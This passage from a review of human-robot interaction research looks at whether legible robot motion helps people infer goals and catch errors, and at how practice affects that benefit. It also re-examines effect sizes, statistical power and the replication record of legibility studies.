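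Legible motion might prompt some unneeded corrections, since a robot that swings wide toward the right hole may look as if it is making a mistake. The strong robot had 160 planned failures in each group. People corrected it 211 times when it moved legibly and 175 times when it moved predictably, so at least 51 corrections were unneeded in the legible group and at least 15 in the predictable group. One or two eager participants could account for the gap, but a larger study should look for it.

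Wang and colleagues give a different reason for recommending predictable rather than legible motion for a robot that often fails. People who put more physical effort into a correction tended to place the shape slightly more precisely when the weak robot moved predictably (ρ = .18), but effort and precision were almost unrelated when it moved legibly (ρ = .01). The difference was significant, but both correlations are weak, so they are weak evidence for choosing how a robot should move.

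A later analysis of the same task confirms that people step in late. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used data from 120 people, who made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 placements. The researchers grouped corrections by how much of its path the robot had completed. They left out corrections made before the 70 percent point because these were too rare, at 6.5 percent of the data.

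Researchers trained a model to predict when people would step in from seven features of the robot's motion, then removed one feature at a time to see whether the predictions got worse. The efficiency of the path and how directly the robot was heading for the correct hole both mattered. Legibility was not among the features they reported as important.

This is only indirect evidence that people ignored legibility. The legibility and efficiency scores are both calculated from path lengths, so the model may lose little when one is missing. People also corrected so late that a feature describing the early motion had few early corrections to predict. But the result suggests that people step in when a path looks wrong, which may not be when they could first have inferred its goal.

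### Letting go when the robot is right

*Legible Shared Autonomy* argues that ambiguous help from a robot causes two problems for the person steering it. When the robot has inferred the right goal, people keep steering because they can't tell that it has. When it has inferred the wrong one, they notice late and have more to undo. Legible help should solve both problems, but the experiments mainly tested whether it solves the first.

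In the simulated experiment, 20 people used a joystick to move a dot towards one of two targets that stood close together. The robot helped in the standard way or with one of two strengths of legible motion. Halfway through, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred:

| | Standard | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly named the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
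| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (1–10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration (1–10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Guessing between two targets would be right 50 percent of the time, so people learned almost nothing from the standard motion by the halfway point. The difference is far larger than in the stopped-video experiments, partly because the two targets lay in nearly the same direction from the start. Medium legibility was about as informative as high legibility. Some people found high legibility too assertive, and it did not raise collaboration ratings further.

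With the real arm, the average size of people's joystick input fell by 27 percent, from 19.96 to 14.50 (p = .004). The task took 12 percent longer, 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91, because the arm took a less direct path, so people's total input fell by only about 18 percent.

The paper's explanation for the lower input, that people handed over control earlier, is plausible, but they could also have pushed the joystick more gently throughout. Recording when they released the joystick would distinguish between these explanations.

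### Why letting go is different from catching errors

Someone who steers less has not necessarily become better at noticing mistakes. The effect of letting go depends on whether the robot has the right goal:

| | Robot has the right goal | Robot has the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Person lets go | Saves effort | The mistake goes through |
| Person keeps steering | Wastes effort | Can correct the mistake |

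Average effort falls if people let go of the controls more often, whether the robot is right or wrong. To show that legible motion also helps people catch mistakes, researchers would have to find that people steered sooner or harder in the trials where the robot was wrong. *Legible Shared Autonomy* acknowledges that it did not directly test a robot that was confident and wrong.

Such a robot could be hard to correct even when its mistake is obvious. In this system, the person normally has 60 percent of the control, but their share falls to as little as 20 percent when the robot is confident and near its inferred goal. If the person then steers in the opposite direction at full speed, the arm still moves towards the wrong goal at 60 percent of full speed until the robot's inference changes. The standard version shares control in the same way, so legible motion isn't the cause, but noticing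 a mistake sooner helps less if the robot keeps moving against the person's correction.

Studies of displays have a similar gap. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) gave the robot a screen that showed the probability it assigned to each goal. In an online study of 25 people, the display made participants more likely to let the robot continue alone. Another 10 people steered a real arm and needed to give less input with the display.

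Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people were also more likely to intervene when the robot was wrong. Their reported results don't establish this, because they combine all trials and show only that people gave up control more often or steered less.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi, et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring recovery from mistakes. Its 25 participants steered a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. The robot always inferred their goal in the same way, but it either gave no feedback or communicated its inference on a screen or by voice. With every kind of feedback, the inferred goal matched the person's actual goal significantly more of the time than with no feedback.

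People may have spotted wrong inferences sooner and steered against them, or they may have steered more clearly from the start, so that fewer arose. The study's results fit either explanation. Belsare and colleagues also counted how often the robot's inferred goal changed, and they describe these changes as corrective inputs. Feedback made the changes less frequent, which the researchers treat as an improvement. But there would also be fewer changes if people failed to notice wrong inferences, so a lower count doesn't by itself show that people corrected mistakes well.

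In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021), participants divided their time between guiding a robot arm and doing another task. A headset showed the goals the robot rated as likely, and a wristband squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance. With both devices, participants spent less time monitoring the robot and stopped guiding it once it had inferred their goal.

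This helps, but the wristband prompts people only when the robot is uncertain. A robot that is confident but wrong wouldn't prompt anyone, and a person who has learned to rely on the prompts may not be watching. Legible motion has the same weakness, since it can reveal a mistake only to someone who is watching.

### What would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would need the robot to make planned mistakes about the goal, mixed unpredictably with correct movements. Most movements should be correct, because someone supervising a robot that fails three times out of four always expects a failure. The robot would make the same mistakes with direct and legible motion, and the researchers would analyze them separately from near misses. In shared autonomy, the researchers would also have to make the robot confident in the wrong goal on some trials.

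Stepping in should also have a cost. If it is free, people can stop the robot whenever they have the slightest doubt, and they will seem to catch every mistake early. If a person has to decide at a given moment, the best rule is:

```
step in when  P(wrong) > U / (U + M)
```

A person should step in once the probability that the robot is making a mistake, P(wrong), exceeds U / (U + M), where U is the penalty for an unneeded correction and M is the penalty for missing a mistake. If U is 1 point and M is 4, the threshold is 20 percent.

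When waiting carries no penalty, though, people do best to keep watching until the last safe moment, as participants seem to have done with the colored shapes. To test whether legibility makes people step in sooner, researchers would therefore need a task where late corrections are worse than early ones, such as cutting something or pouring a liquid. They would also have to count unneeded corrections, since people can step in sooner just by becoming more suspicious.

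Researchers also need to decide which moment to measure reaction times from. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), a case study of five people, facial reactions began on average 0.02 seconds before the moment the researchers had marked as the start of the error. The standard deviation was 2.21 seconds, so some reactions came well before that moment and others well after.

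In a field study, *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), almost 98 percent of errors drew a reaction, but people took 18.81 seconds on average to react. The large standard deviation, 36.56 seconds, suggests that a few reactions came very late. When a robot made several errors, people physically stepped in to help in 69 percent of interactions, and in 46 percent they disengaged, for example by looking at their phone or walking away.

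*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) used the robot's path and grip to identify when an error occurred, then measured how long an automatic system took to detect it from the participant's reaction or explicit report. For a mistake about the goal, this measurement would start too late, because a supervisor may be able to tell that the robot has chosen the wrong hole long before it drops the shape.

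It would be better to start from the first evidence, meaning the earliest point at which an attentive person could tell that the goal was wrong. Researchers could find this point with a stopped-video test on a separate group of people. The time before a correction then has two parts:

```
time until correction = time until first evidence + time from evidence to correction
```

Legible motion should shorten the time until the first evidence of an error appears. The time from that evidence to the person's correction would show whether people use the earlier evidence or simply wait longer before acting. If the first evidence comes after 2 seconds instead of 3, but people then wait 4 seconds instead of 3, they still correct the robot after 6 seconds. A study should report both times, because reporting only the second would make legible motion look harmful in this example and would hide its benefit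 if people always waited equally long.

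## Does the benefit last once people know the robot?

Nobody yet knows whether legible motion still helps people who have worked with a robot for weeks, because most study participants spend no more than a few minutes with one. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 150 trials per robot. People improved only slightly with an arm that always reached straight for its target, and by the end they did better with an arm that had learned to move legibly.

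Practice could change the benefit of legible motion in three ways. People may learn to read small cues in direct motion that newcomers miss, which would shrink the benefit. They may learn the robot's legible style and stop being puzzled by its swings, which would increase the benefit. Or the task may become so routine that they know the robot's next goal before it moves, so neither path would give them new information about it.

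According to the observer model, people could get much better at reading direct motion without the advantage of legible motion disappearing. If practice doubled the weight a person gives to a detour in the two-cup example, they would be 90 percent sure of the right-hand cup after the hand had traveled 19 cm on the direct path, down from 28, and 12 cm on the bent path, down from 20. The bent path's advantage would shrink only from 8 cm to 7.

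Routine has a stronger effect, because someone who is already 95 percent sure which cup comes next has passed the 90 percent mark before the robot moves. One participant in the tea-order experiment by Dragan and colleagues became that sure within a single session, after noticing that the robot always took the cups in the same order.

### 150 trials with each robot

*Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (Dinh, Oguz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people learn to read direct motion as well as legible motion. In virtual reality, a robot arm reached for one of three colored targets. The person moved a controller to their own target of the same color as soon as they felt confident which one the robot was reaching for. The robot chose its target at random, so people always had to infer it from the motion.

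Fourteen people each worked with two robots, half in one order and half in the other. One robot always moved in a straight line. The other varied its path and gradually shifted towards the paths that people read quickly and correctly. Before the 150 trials, participants did 30 practice trials in which the paths didn't change.

The time people took fell by about 10 percent with the learning robot and 4.5 percent with the straight-line robot. A combined measure of time and wrong predictions fell by 22 and 3.8 percent, respectively. People did better with the straight-line robot at first, because some of the movements the learning robot tried were hard to read. From the sixth of the ten rounds on, they did better with the learning robot.

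People got slightly quicker at reading straight reaches, but the gain was smaller than with the learning robot. They may have learned more than the measured 4.5 percent, since they had already done the 30 practice trials when measurement began. Dinh and colleagues also appear to have scaled each person's times to that person's first round. If the learning robot's early reaches were harder to read than straight ones, part of its 10 percent gain only offset that slower start.

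The difference in the last round was significant, though probably less clearly than the paper claims. With 14 people, the reported t of 3.185 gives a p-value of about .007, but the paper reports p < .001. The analysis may have treated repeated movements by the same person as independent.

The learning robot also kept changing its path, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep improving with a fixed legible style.

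### How well can people learn a robot's motion?

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) studied what people learn from watching a robot repeatedly. They tested predictability, so participants knew the goal and had to say how the robot would reach it.

The robot, HERB, reached for a bottle on a table. In each of six test situations, 25 people recruited online saw a picture of the robot before it moved and spent a minute imagining the reach. They then watched three videos of different reaches and chose the one that matched their expectation, or "None". Between two rounds of this test, they watched HERB reach for the bottle in 13 positions on a grid, starting with the simplest reaches. The researchers told them to try to learn how the robot moved.

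Another 24 people did the same with less natural motion. For this version, the researchers made the planner move the wrist less and the shoulder more, the opposite of what people do when they reach. The share of correct choices was:

| Motion | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| More natural | 62% | 77% |
| Less natural | 34% | 48% |

Picking one of the three videos at random would be right 33 percent of the time. Practice helped significantly with both kinds of motion, but people who had practiced with the less natural motion still did worse on it than people without practice did on the more natural one. When the natural path was among the options, people chose it 48 percent of the time and chose the path they had just been watching 43 percent of the time.

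Even with natural motion, practice helped in only some new situations. Accuracy reached 84 percent in situations people had seen in practice. It also improved when the bottle was in a familiar position but the arm started elsewhere or had to avoid a new obstacle. It didn't improve for two bottle positions at the limits of the task that weren't in the practice videos.

Watching more videos didn't help either. With the less natural motion, people who saw 21 examples did no better than those who saw 13, and those who saw 29 did worse. The drop may be due to chance, since one test gave p = .03 and another gave p = .07.

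These were favorable conditions for learning, with a single task, ordered examples and instructions to pay attention. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the first test may have inflated the improvement by showing people what to look for. Someone working beside a robot while thinking about their own job might learn less from each reach, though they would see many more.

Better teaching can help people recognize a robot's motion. In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues (2023) used a robot arm that moved one joint at a time, starting with the wrist. People who had seen no examples picked the right video 2 percent of the time, because nearly all of them chose the natural motion. Those who watched examples of the wrist-first motion were right 52 percent of the time, and those who saw each example beside a wrong one, in which the shoulder moved first, were right 70 percent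 of the time.

The benefit of showing wrong examples is less certain than those averages suggest. The overall difference between the two taught groups was not significant (p = .08). It was significant in situations that people hadn't seen before (p = .01), but that analysis seems to have counted each person twice. The planner that produced the wrong examples also supplied one of the wrong answers in the test, so the group that saw those examples had practiced rejecting its output.

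Both experiments suggest that people won't get used to just any robot motion. The advantage of legible motion over an erratic functional path may therefore last longer than its advantage over a direct path, which people can predict fairly well from the start. But neither experiment had people infer a goal. Knowing how a robot reaches for each of two cups doesn't help people tell early on which one it is reaching for if both reaches begin the same way.

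### Familiarity and distance

Knowing how a robot moves can also make people bolder. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to the real HERB as they could while still confident that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the practice videos, they stood about 19 cm closer on average (p = .003), and half of them were too close to be safe.

Participants' comfort ratings hardly changed, rising from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7. The ratings had little room to rise, so the distance people kept from the robot was the more informative measure. That distance may still partly reflect something other than learning, since people may also stand closer to a robot the second time because nothing happened the first time. Nobody repeated the test without watching the videos, so the study can't separate the two effects.

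Five of the eight people who had watched natural motion stood too close, compared with three of the eight who had watched less natural motion. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it discourages people from trusting the robot too much. The idea is worth testing, but a difference of two people is very weak evidence for it.

### Twenty minutes with a first robot

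In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) tracked the comfort of 40 students who had never worked with a physical robot. Each student screwed nuts onto bolts on a table while a robot arm removed blocks from the same surface. The students did this 12 times in about 20 minutes and rated their comfort from 0 to 10 after every round.

The study had a between-subjects design with eight groups of five, which covered every combination of three factors:

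- The robot's target was either inside or outside the area where the person's hands were working.
- The robot moved at an average of about 10 or 19 cm per second.
- The robot took either a straight path to the block or a path meant to be legible.

People were significantly more comfortable when the robot stayed out of their workspace (p = .0001), and their comfort fluctuated less from round to round. Neither legibility (p = .57) nor speed (p = .99) significantly affected comfort. A questionnaire after the last round gave the same result.

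This is weak evidence about legible motion, because the researchers designed the legible paths by hand and don't report checking whether people recognized the target sooner. The arm first lined up with the grid column that held its target, at a height that depended on how far down the column the block was. Howell and colleagues believe this is legible because the grid is so noticeable. Lining up probably reveals the column, but a newcomer would have to learn what the height means.

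The students also had little use for guessing early which block the robot would take. A screen showed them which bolt to work on, and they didn't need to know which block was gone until they had to replace it. Knowing sooner could help them keep their hands out of the way, but it couldn't help them start their next step.

The researchers also used videos to measure how much of each round people spent idle when they could have been working. People stalled more in the early rounds, especially the second to the fifth, and later moved more at the same time as the robot. Slow legible motion made people stall considerably more than fast legible motion in those early rounds, but speed made little difference with straight paths.

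Howell and colleagues speculate that a slow, indirect path confused people, who paused to work out what the robot was doing. If so, the difference faded as people learned the robot's style, which would fit the idea that the benefit of legible motion can grow with practice. However, only 10 participants were in the slow, legible condition. The paper also reports the interaction as F(8, 32), but an interaction between two two-level factors has one degree of freedom, not eight. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

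### Novelty, habituation and learning

People's behavior around a robot can change over time for at least four reasons. The novelty of the machine excites them at first, but this soon fades. They also habituate to the robot's presence and react to it less, for example by no longer freezing when the arm comes near. They may learn to read the robot's motion and so infer its goal sooner or more accurately. Finally, they get better at their own part of the task, which can look like any of the other three changes.

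The stalling results could reflect all of these factors except novelty, which would more likely keep people watching than make them uneasy. Questionnaires can help a little in telling the factors apart. The one in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes separate questions about whether the robot became easier to interact with, whether people adapted their own behavior, and how tired they became.

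A more direct method would be to change the robot's style of motion after people have practiced with it. People who have learned the old style should then slow down, while those who have only got used to the robot's presence should do just as well as before. An easier first step would be to compare the early and late halves of the 64 placements that each person supervised in the study by Wang and colleagues.

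People can learn to predict a robot very quickly. In *Do You See what I See?*, people had to predict a robot's actions from what it could perceive. They were right 26 percent of the time on the first trial, 64 percent on the second and 73 percent on the third, with little change after that. As with the turn signals in the hallway, seeing the robot act once or twice was enough to correct a wrong assumption.

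Recent studies of other tasks also found large practice effects:

- In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), people shared control of a robotic hand with an automatic system. Their average time fell from 306 seconds on the first trial to 251 on the second and 235 on the third.
- In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), pairs of people controlled a humanoid robot remotely. Each block of practice cut the time for the harder of two flipping movements by about 25 percent, more than the largest estimated effect of the feedback that the study was testing. The easier movement showed no clear improvement.
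- Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, recorded changes in how hard people pulled and how they used their hands as they took more objects from a robot.

These effects are at least as large as many differences between legible and direct motion. A short experiment may therefore measure the benefit while people are still learning the task, and the benefit could rise or fall once they have learned it. Averaging over trials hides any such change. *Legible Shared Autonomy*, for example, averaged each person's five trials with each kind of help in its main analysis of the real arm.

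Fading novelty could also reduce the benefit of legible motion, even if people learn nothing about the robot. People watch a new robot closely, so they see the start of its movement, but they will miss it if they later stop looking. An experienced worker may be good at inferring the robot's goal from its motion but rarely look at it, and the observer model can't predict which effect is larger.

### From seconds to months

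Most participants have spent very little time with any one kind of motion:

| Experiment | What each person met with one kind of motion |
|---|---|
| Stopped videos of reaching | One reach |
| Handovers with gaze | One handover |
| Tea orders (Dragan and colleagues) | Four orders, one of them ambiguous |
| Real arm in shared control (*Legible Shared Autonomy*) | Five trials, or about 56 seconds of steering |
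| Hallway crossings (Goyal and colleagues) | Six crossings, or about half a minute of walking |
| Shared assembly (Howell and colleagues) | 12 rounds in about 20 minutes |
| Virtual reaching (Dinh and colleagues) | 150 trials |

The hallway figure assumes that people crossed at their average speed without stopping. A worker who shares a bench with a robot could exceed all of these totals, including the 150 trials, in a day.

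Researchers have studied other robots for much longer. In *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction Using Task- and Scenario-Based Prototyping* (2015), Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues had 12 people use a robot over eight weeks in a house set up for research. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months. Neither study was designed to compare legible with direct motion, and there seems to be no such comparison lasting days or weeks.

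*Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a long-term study of a robot that serves coffee, attributes the shortage of such studies to the effort and practical difficulties of running them in natural settings. A long-term study of legible motion would also need to keep presenting people with ambiguous situations, or it would mostly measure how quickly they memorized the routine.

In the home study, people's opinions of the robot fell at first and rose again after longer use. A trial of legible motion that ended during the dip could get lower questionnaire scores than the same people would give a few months later, so the trial would need a comparison group using a direct-moving robot over the same period.

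## How large are the effects, and do they replicate?

Legible motion can help people infer a robot's intent much sooner, but most studies are too small to measure the effect well. Several teams have found effects in the same direction, which is weaker evidence than a successful replication. The main review of replication in human-robot interaction describes no replications of legibility experiments.

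### Effect size and power

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the number of people in the study. A trivial difference can be significant in a huge study, and a large one can miss significance in a small study. An effect size describes only the difference itself. One common measure is Cohen's d:

```
d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation
```

The standard deviation is roughly how far people typically are from the average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a d of 0.5, a random person from the better group does better than a random person from the other group about 64 percent of the time.

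In Goyal and colleagues' hallway study of attentive people, Social Momentum ended conflicts 1.35 seconds earlier than the controller with no legibility. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 1.15 seconds, which gives an effect size (d) of about 1.2. Competence ratings rose by 0.70 points with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so d is about 0.4. The effect on behavior was roughly three times as large as the effect on opinion, although the robot's own swerve contributed to the behavioral result.

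The difference in competence ratings was significant even though the intervals overlap (5.19 to 6.31 for Social Momentum, 4.50 to 5.61 without legibility). This can happen because the intervals include differences in how generously people rate robots, which the within-subjects comparison removes.

Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. A study with two groups of 20 people will detect a medium effect (d = 0.5) only about a third of the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, the study needs 64 people in each group.

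Two of the null results for legible motion come from small comparisons. In a shared assembly task, Howell and colleagues compared 20 people who worked with legible motion to 20 who worked with straight paths. Wang and colleagues also had 20 people for each kind of motion. Comparisons of this size can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.9 or larger, so neither study rules out a medium benefit.

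Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With 20 people per group, a difference is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.64. If the true value is 0.5, every significant result is an overestimate, and the average one is about 0.85. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, call this the "winner's curse". They examined nine meta-analyses on topics such as trust and personal space. The median sample size, where reported, ranged from 21 to 37 people, and most of the effects seemed small to moderate. They infer that many user studies in the field have too little statistical power.

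### The main studies side by side

The d values below are approximate and calculated from published statistics, except the handover value, which is based on the paper's own comparison with the variation between people. "Direct" means predictable motion.

| Study | People and design | Comparison | Effect on behavior | Effect on ratings | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped videos (Dragan and Srinivasa) | About 247, between-subjects | Legible and direct | Score 6.75 against 5.73 (d ≈ 0.3) | Legible reach matched expectations less well, by 0.8 points out of 7 | Dot, robot and person |
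| Tea orders (Dragan and colleagues) | 18, within-subjects | Legible and direct | Coordination time 33% shorter (d ≈ 1.0) | 12 of 18 preferred legible motion | Total task time, trust, safety |
| Pouring into a bin (Chang and colleagues) | 18, within-subjects | Legible and direct | Moved marginally sooner (p < .09) | Higher fluency and capability | Time from moving to pouring |
| Serving water (Faria and colleagues) | 33, within-subjects | Legible and direct | None clear | 13 found legible motion least confusing, 9 direct | Time to understand the robot |
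| Handover gaze (Moon and colleagues) | 96, between-subjects | Gaze at handover spot and at floor | Reached 0.63 s sooner (d ≈ 1) | None clear | Preference, naturalness |
| Crossing a room (Che and colleagues) | 12, within-subjects | Communicative motion and collision avoidance | Appropriate choice in 61% of trials against 39% | Trust 4.6 against 3.3 out of 7 | Choices when the robot went first |
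| Hallway, attentive (Goyal and colleagues) | 45, within-subjects | Social Momentum and no legibility | Conflict ended 1.35 s earlier (d ≈ 1.2) | Competence 0.70 points higher out of 9 (d ≈ 0.4) | Perceived legibility, path irregularity |
| Hallway, distracted (Goyal and colleagues) | 45, within-subjects | Social Momentum and no legibility | Conflict ended 1.54 s earlier | None clear | All ratings |
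| Correcting an arm (Wang and colleagues) | 60, between-subjects | Legible and direct | None clear | None reported | Missed and unneeded corrections |
| Shared assembly (Howell and colleagues) | 40, between-subjects | Legible and direct | More early stalling when legible motion was slow | None clear | Comfort |
| Shared control of an arm (*Legible Shared Autonomy*) | 15, within-subjects | Legible and standard help | Input 27% lower, task 12% longer | More intuitive, better collaboration | None reported |

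The largest effects are on measures closely tied to reading the robot's intent, such as coordination time. Effects on task completion and general opinions are smaller or less certain. Ranking the studies by effect size (d) would be misleading because they used different baselines.

The drawback of a longer path can be as consistent as the benefit. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, all 15 people took longer to finish the task with legible help, as shown by a test statistic of zero for task duration. The effect size was about d = 0.9.

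### A second look at the tea orders

The tea-order experiment is the best-known test of legible motion in a shared task, and its statistics probably understate its evidence. Dragan and colleagues describe their analysis as repeated-measures, meaning that it should take account of the same people appearing in every condition. But they report their main results as F(2, 51). The second number reflects how much independent information the analysis has for estimating random variation:

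```
54 measurements from 54 different people:   54 − 3 = 51
18 people who each meet three conditions:   (18 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 34
```

The published figure fits 54 independent observations, whereas 18 people each tested in all three conditions would normally give F(2, 34). The paper also reports that the type of motion explained 67 percent of the variation in coordination time and 56 percent in total task time. These percentages match the published F values if the analysis ignored which measurements came from the same person.

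This kind of error usually makes a within-subjects difference harder to detect. In an invented example, legible motion saves an average of 1 second, total times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and people's times with the two motions correlate at 0.6. Comparing 18 people with themselves gives a p-value of about .03, while treating the same 36 measurements as coming from 36 different people gives about .14.

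The published counts allow a rough check. Fifteen of the 18 participants had a lower total task time with legible motion than with predictable motion. If the motions were equally good, each person would be as likely to be faster with one as with the other, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 130 experiments. This is a two-sided sign test, and it gives p = .008, where the paper reports p = .27. For coordination time, where 17 of 18 were faster, the same test gives about .0001 instead of .01. (Both sign tests are recalculations from the counts and don't appear in the paper.)

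The recalculation is good evidence that the drop in most people's total time was not due to chance. Practice is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers fully balanced the order of the three motions.

A sign test doesn't show how much time people saved because it ignores the size of each difference. Three people who were much slower could cancel out 15 who were slightly faster. The paper's p-values give a rough idea of the effect sizes. With 18 measurements per motion, p = .27 corresponds to a d of about 0.5 for total task time, and p = .01 to a d of about 1.0 for coordination time. The gain in total time may therefore have been moderate, but with so few people the estimate is very uncertain.

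A test chosen after seeing the counts also deserves less weight than one chosen in advance. A paired analysis of the original times would be better, because it would use the size of each person's gain as well as its direction. Participants probably did finish their own part sooner, and the published null result shouldn't count as evidence against that until someone runs this analysis.

### Why trials are not people

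Ignoring who produced each measurement has the opposite effect when each person experiences only one condition. Wang and colleagues treated about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, and they warn that this may have inflated their statistics. Someone who steps in late once will probably do so again, so the thirtieth correction from one person adds less information than the first from someone new.

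A standard formula estimates how many independent observations the data are worth:

```
effective number = total observations / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

Here m is the average number of observations per person, and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same person. With 1,950 corrections from 60 people, m is 32.5. The paper doesn't report the correlation, but if it is 0.2, the denominator is 7.3 and the corrections carry about as much information as 267 independent ones. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of corrections from the same 60 people would carry no more information than 300 independent ones.

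This matters for the paper's timing results. Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect of competence depended on how the robot moved, using three measures of when people stepped in. All three tests were highly significant. Dividing their F values by 7.3 gives a rough correction:

| Measure | Published p-value | Rough p-value if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| How far the robot's apparent goal was from the correct one | .0081 | .52 |
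| Time until correction | < .0001 | .05 |
| Share of the path left | < .0001 | .01 |

The first result is no longer significant and the second is borderline. These values depend on the assumed correlation, so they show that the original results are fragile but don't replace them. A model with a term for each participant would estimate the correlation from the data.

The problem doesn't affect the paper's results for missed and unneeded corrections in the same way. For those, Wang and colleagues calculated one rate per person and reported F(1, 54), which has the correct degrees of freedom for 60 people in six groups.

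### One path standing for a whole style

Even a study with hundreds of people may test only one legible path, so its result applies to new people watching that path but not necessarily to other paths or arrangements of objects. The choice of path can matter a great deal, as the experiment with exaggerated reaches showed.

A simple formula shows why adding people doesn't solve this:

```
typical error = √( L² / number of layouts + S² / number of people )
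```

L is how much the true benefit varies between layouts, and S is how much it varies between people. Suppose that L is 0.5 seconds and S is 1 second. With one layout and 18 people, the typical error in estimating the average benefit is 0.55 seconds. Recruiting 180 people reduces it only to 0.51, but showing six layouts to the original 18 reduces it to 0.31. (The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that everyone sees every layout.)

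The tea-order experiment used one ambiguous layout and one fixed path for each kind of motion. This made the comparison clean, but the 33 percent gain may not hold for other paths. The hallway results depend less on a single path because the robot planned a new one at each of the 270 encounters per controller, but they still come from one hallway, one robot, and one tuning of each controller.

Dragan and colleagues chose an extreme path for functional motion, which makes the effect look larger. If they picked the least legible of five paths and legibility followed a bell curve, that path would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations less legible than a typical one. This inflates only the comparisons with functional motion, but researchers who pick an ambiguous layout and then tune a legible path for it may also find a larger benefit than average.

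Randomly drawing layouts from the robot's real work would avoid this.

### Missing results and many measures

Journals and conferences tend to favor new and significant findings, so null results are more likely to go unpublished. Leichtmann and colleagues expect this publication bias in human-robot interaction because the field's incentives resemble those in psychology. They also mention signs of it in a meta-analysis of personality research. If the bias affects legibility research, published effect sizes are too large on average.

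Null results for legible motion get published, but often in papers that also report another, positive result. Wang and colleagues found an effect of the robot's competence, Howell and colleagues found an effect of working in the same space, and Faria and colleagues found an advantage for their hybrid. A small study that compared only legible and direct motion and found no difference would have been harder to publish. This is a guess from a few papers, since unpublished studies can't be counted.

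Measuring many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. Leichtmann and colleagues calculate that five independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one. The first hallway study had 12 planned measures, which would raise the chance to 46 percent if they were independent. They are related, so the real figure is lower. Goyal and colleagues also corrected their comparisons between controllers, but one significant rating among many is still weak evidence.

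A preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, would show which results they had predicted. It would have been especially useful for conflict-resolution time, a measure Goyal and colleagues added in a longer paper after describing both hallway studies in a short report based on ratings. Because they already had the second study's data when they introduced the measure, that study's result can't count as an independent test of it.

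Incomplete reporting makes it hard to combine studies. According to Leichtmann and colleagues, meta-analysts had to exclude some studies that lacked basic statistics. The tea-order paper gives the percentage reduction in coordination time but shows the average times only in a graph. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues) proposes a standard format for study details, which researchers could put in an appendix when a paper has no room. For legible motion, the most useful additions would be each participant's average times and a file of the robot's paths.

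### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

A direct replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible with new people, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different robot, task or measure. If a direct replication with enough people fails, the original result may have been a false positive. A conceptual replication may fail because of the change in robot or task.

In one large psychology project, researchers counted 39 of 100 effects as replicated. Researchers disagree about how worrying such figures are, as Davis-Stober (2025) explains in *How can we make sound replication decisions*. Some argue that even a healthy field would produce many findings that don't replicate, partly because methods and populations change.

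Human-robot interaction has far fewer replications. The clearest warning in the review by Leichtmann and colleagues comes from Ullman, Aladia and Malle, who doubted one of their own findings because it came from only 42 people. They tried again with 140 people and a different robot, with 200 people and the original robot, and with 396 people online. Most of the original results did not appear in any of the three studies, and the team concluded that its main finding was a false positive.

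In *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot*, Strait, Lier and colleagues (2020) successfully replicated the finding that people take a robot partner's part in a simple task into account when they respond. They built a shared system to make a small humanoid robot behave identically in three laboratories, in Germany, the American Midwest and on the border between Mexico and the United States. The effect appeared at all three sites, with 47, 51 and 72 people. Lost data prevented some sites from testing a second hypothesis, about how people perceived the robot.

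These are too few cases to estimate how often findings in the field replicate. According to the IEEE RO-MAN workshop announcement *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), the size of the problem "is yet unknown". The organizers of a later workshop, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, are planning a series of joint replications called Many Robots, but they still need to identify suitable studies, choose robots and find ways to encourage the original researchers to cooperate.

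None of the replications Leichtmann and colleagues describe is about legible motion, and none of their nine meta-analyses focuses on it. Goyal and colleagues' 2026 survey of earlier legibility research doesn't mention a direct replication either. A little-known one may exist, but later papers don't seem to rely on it.

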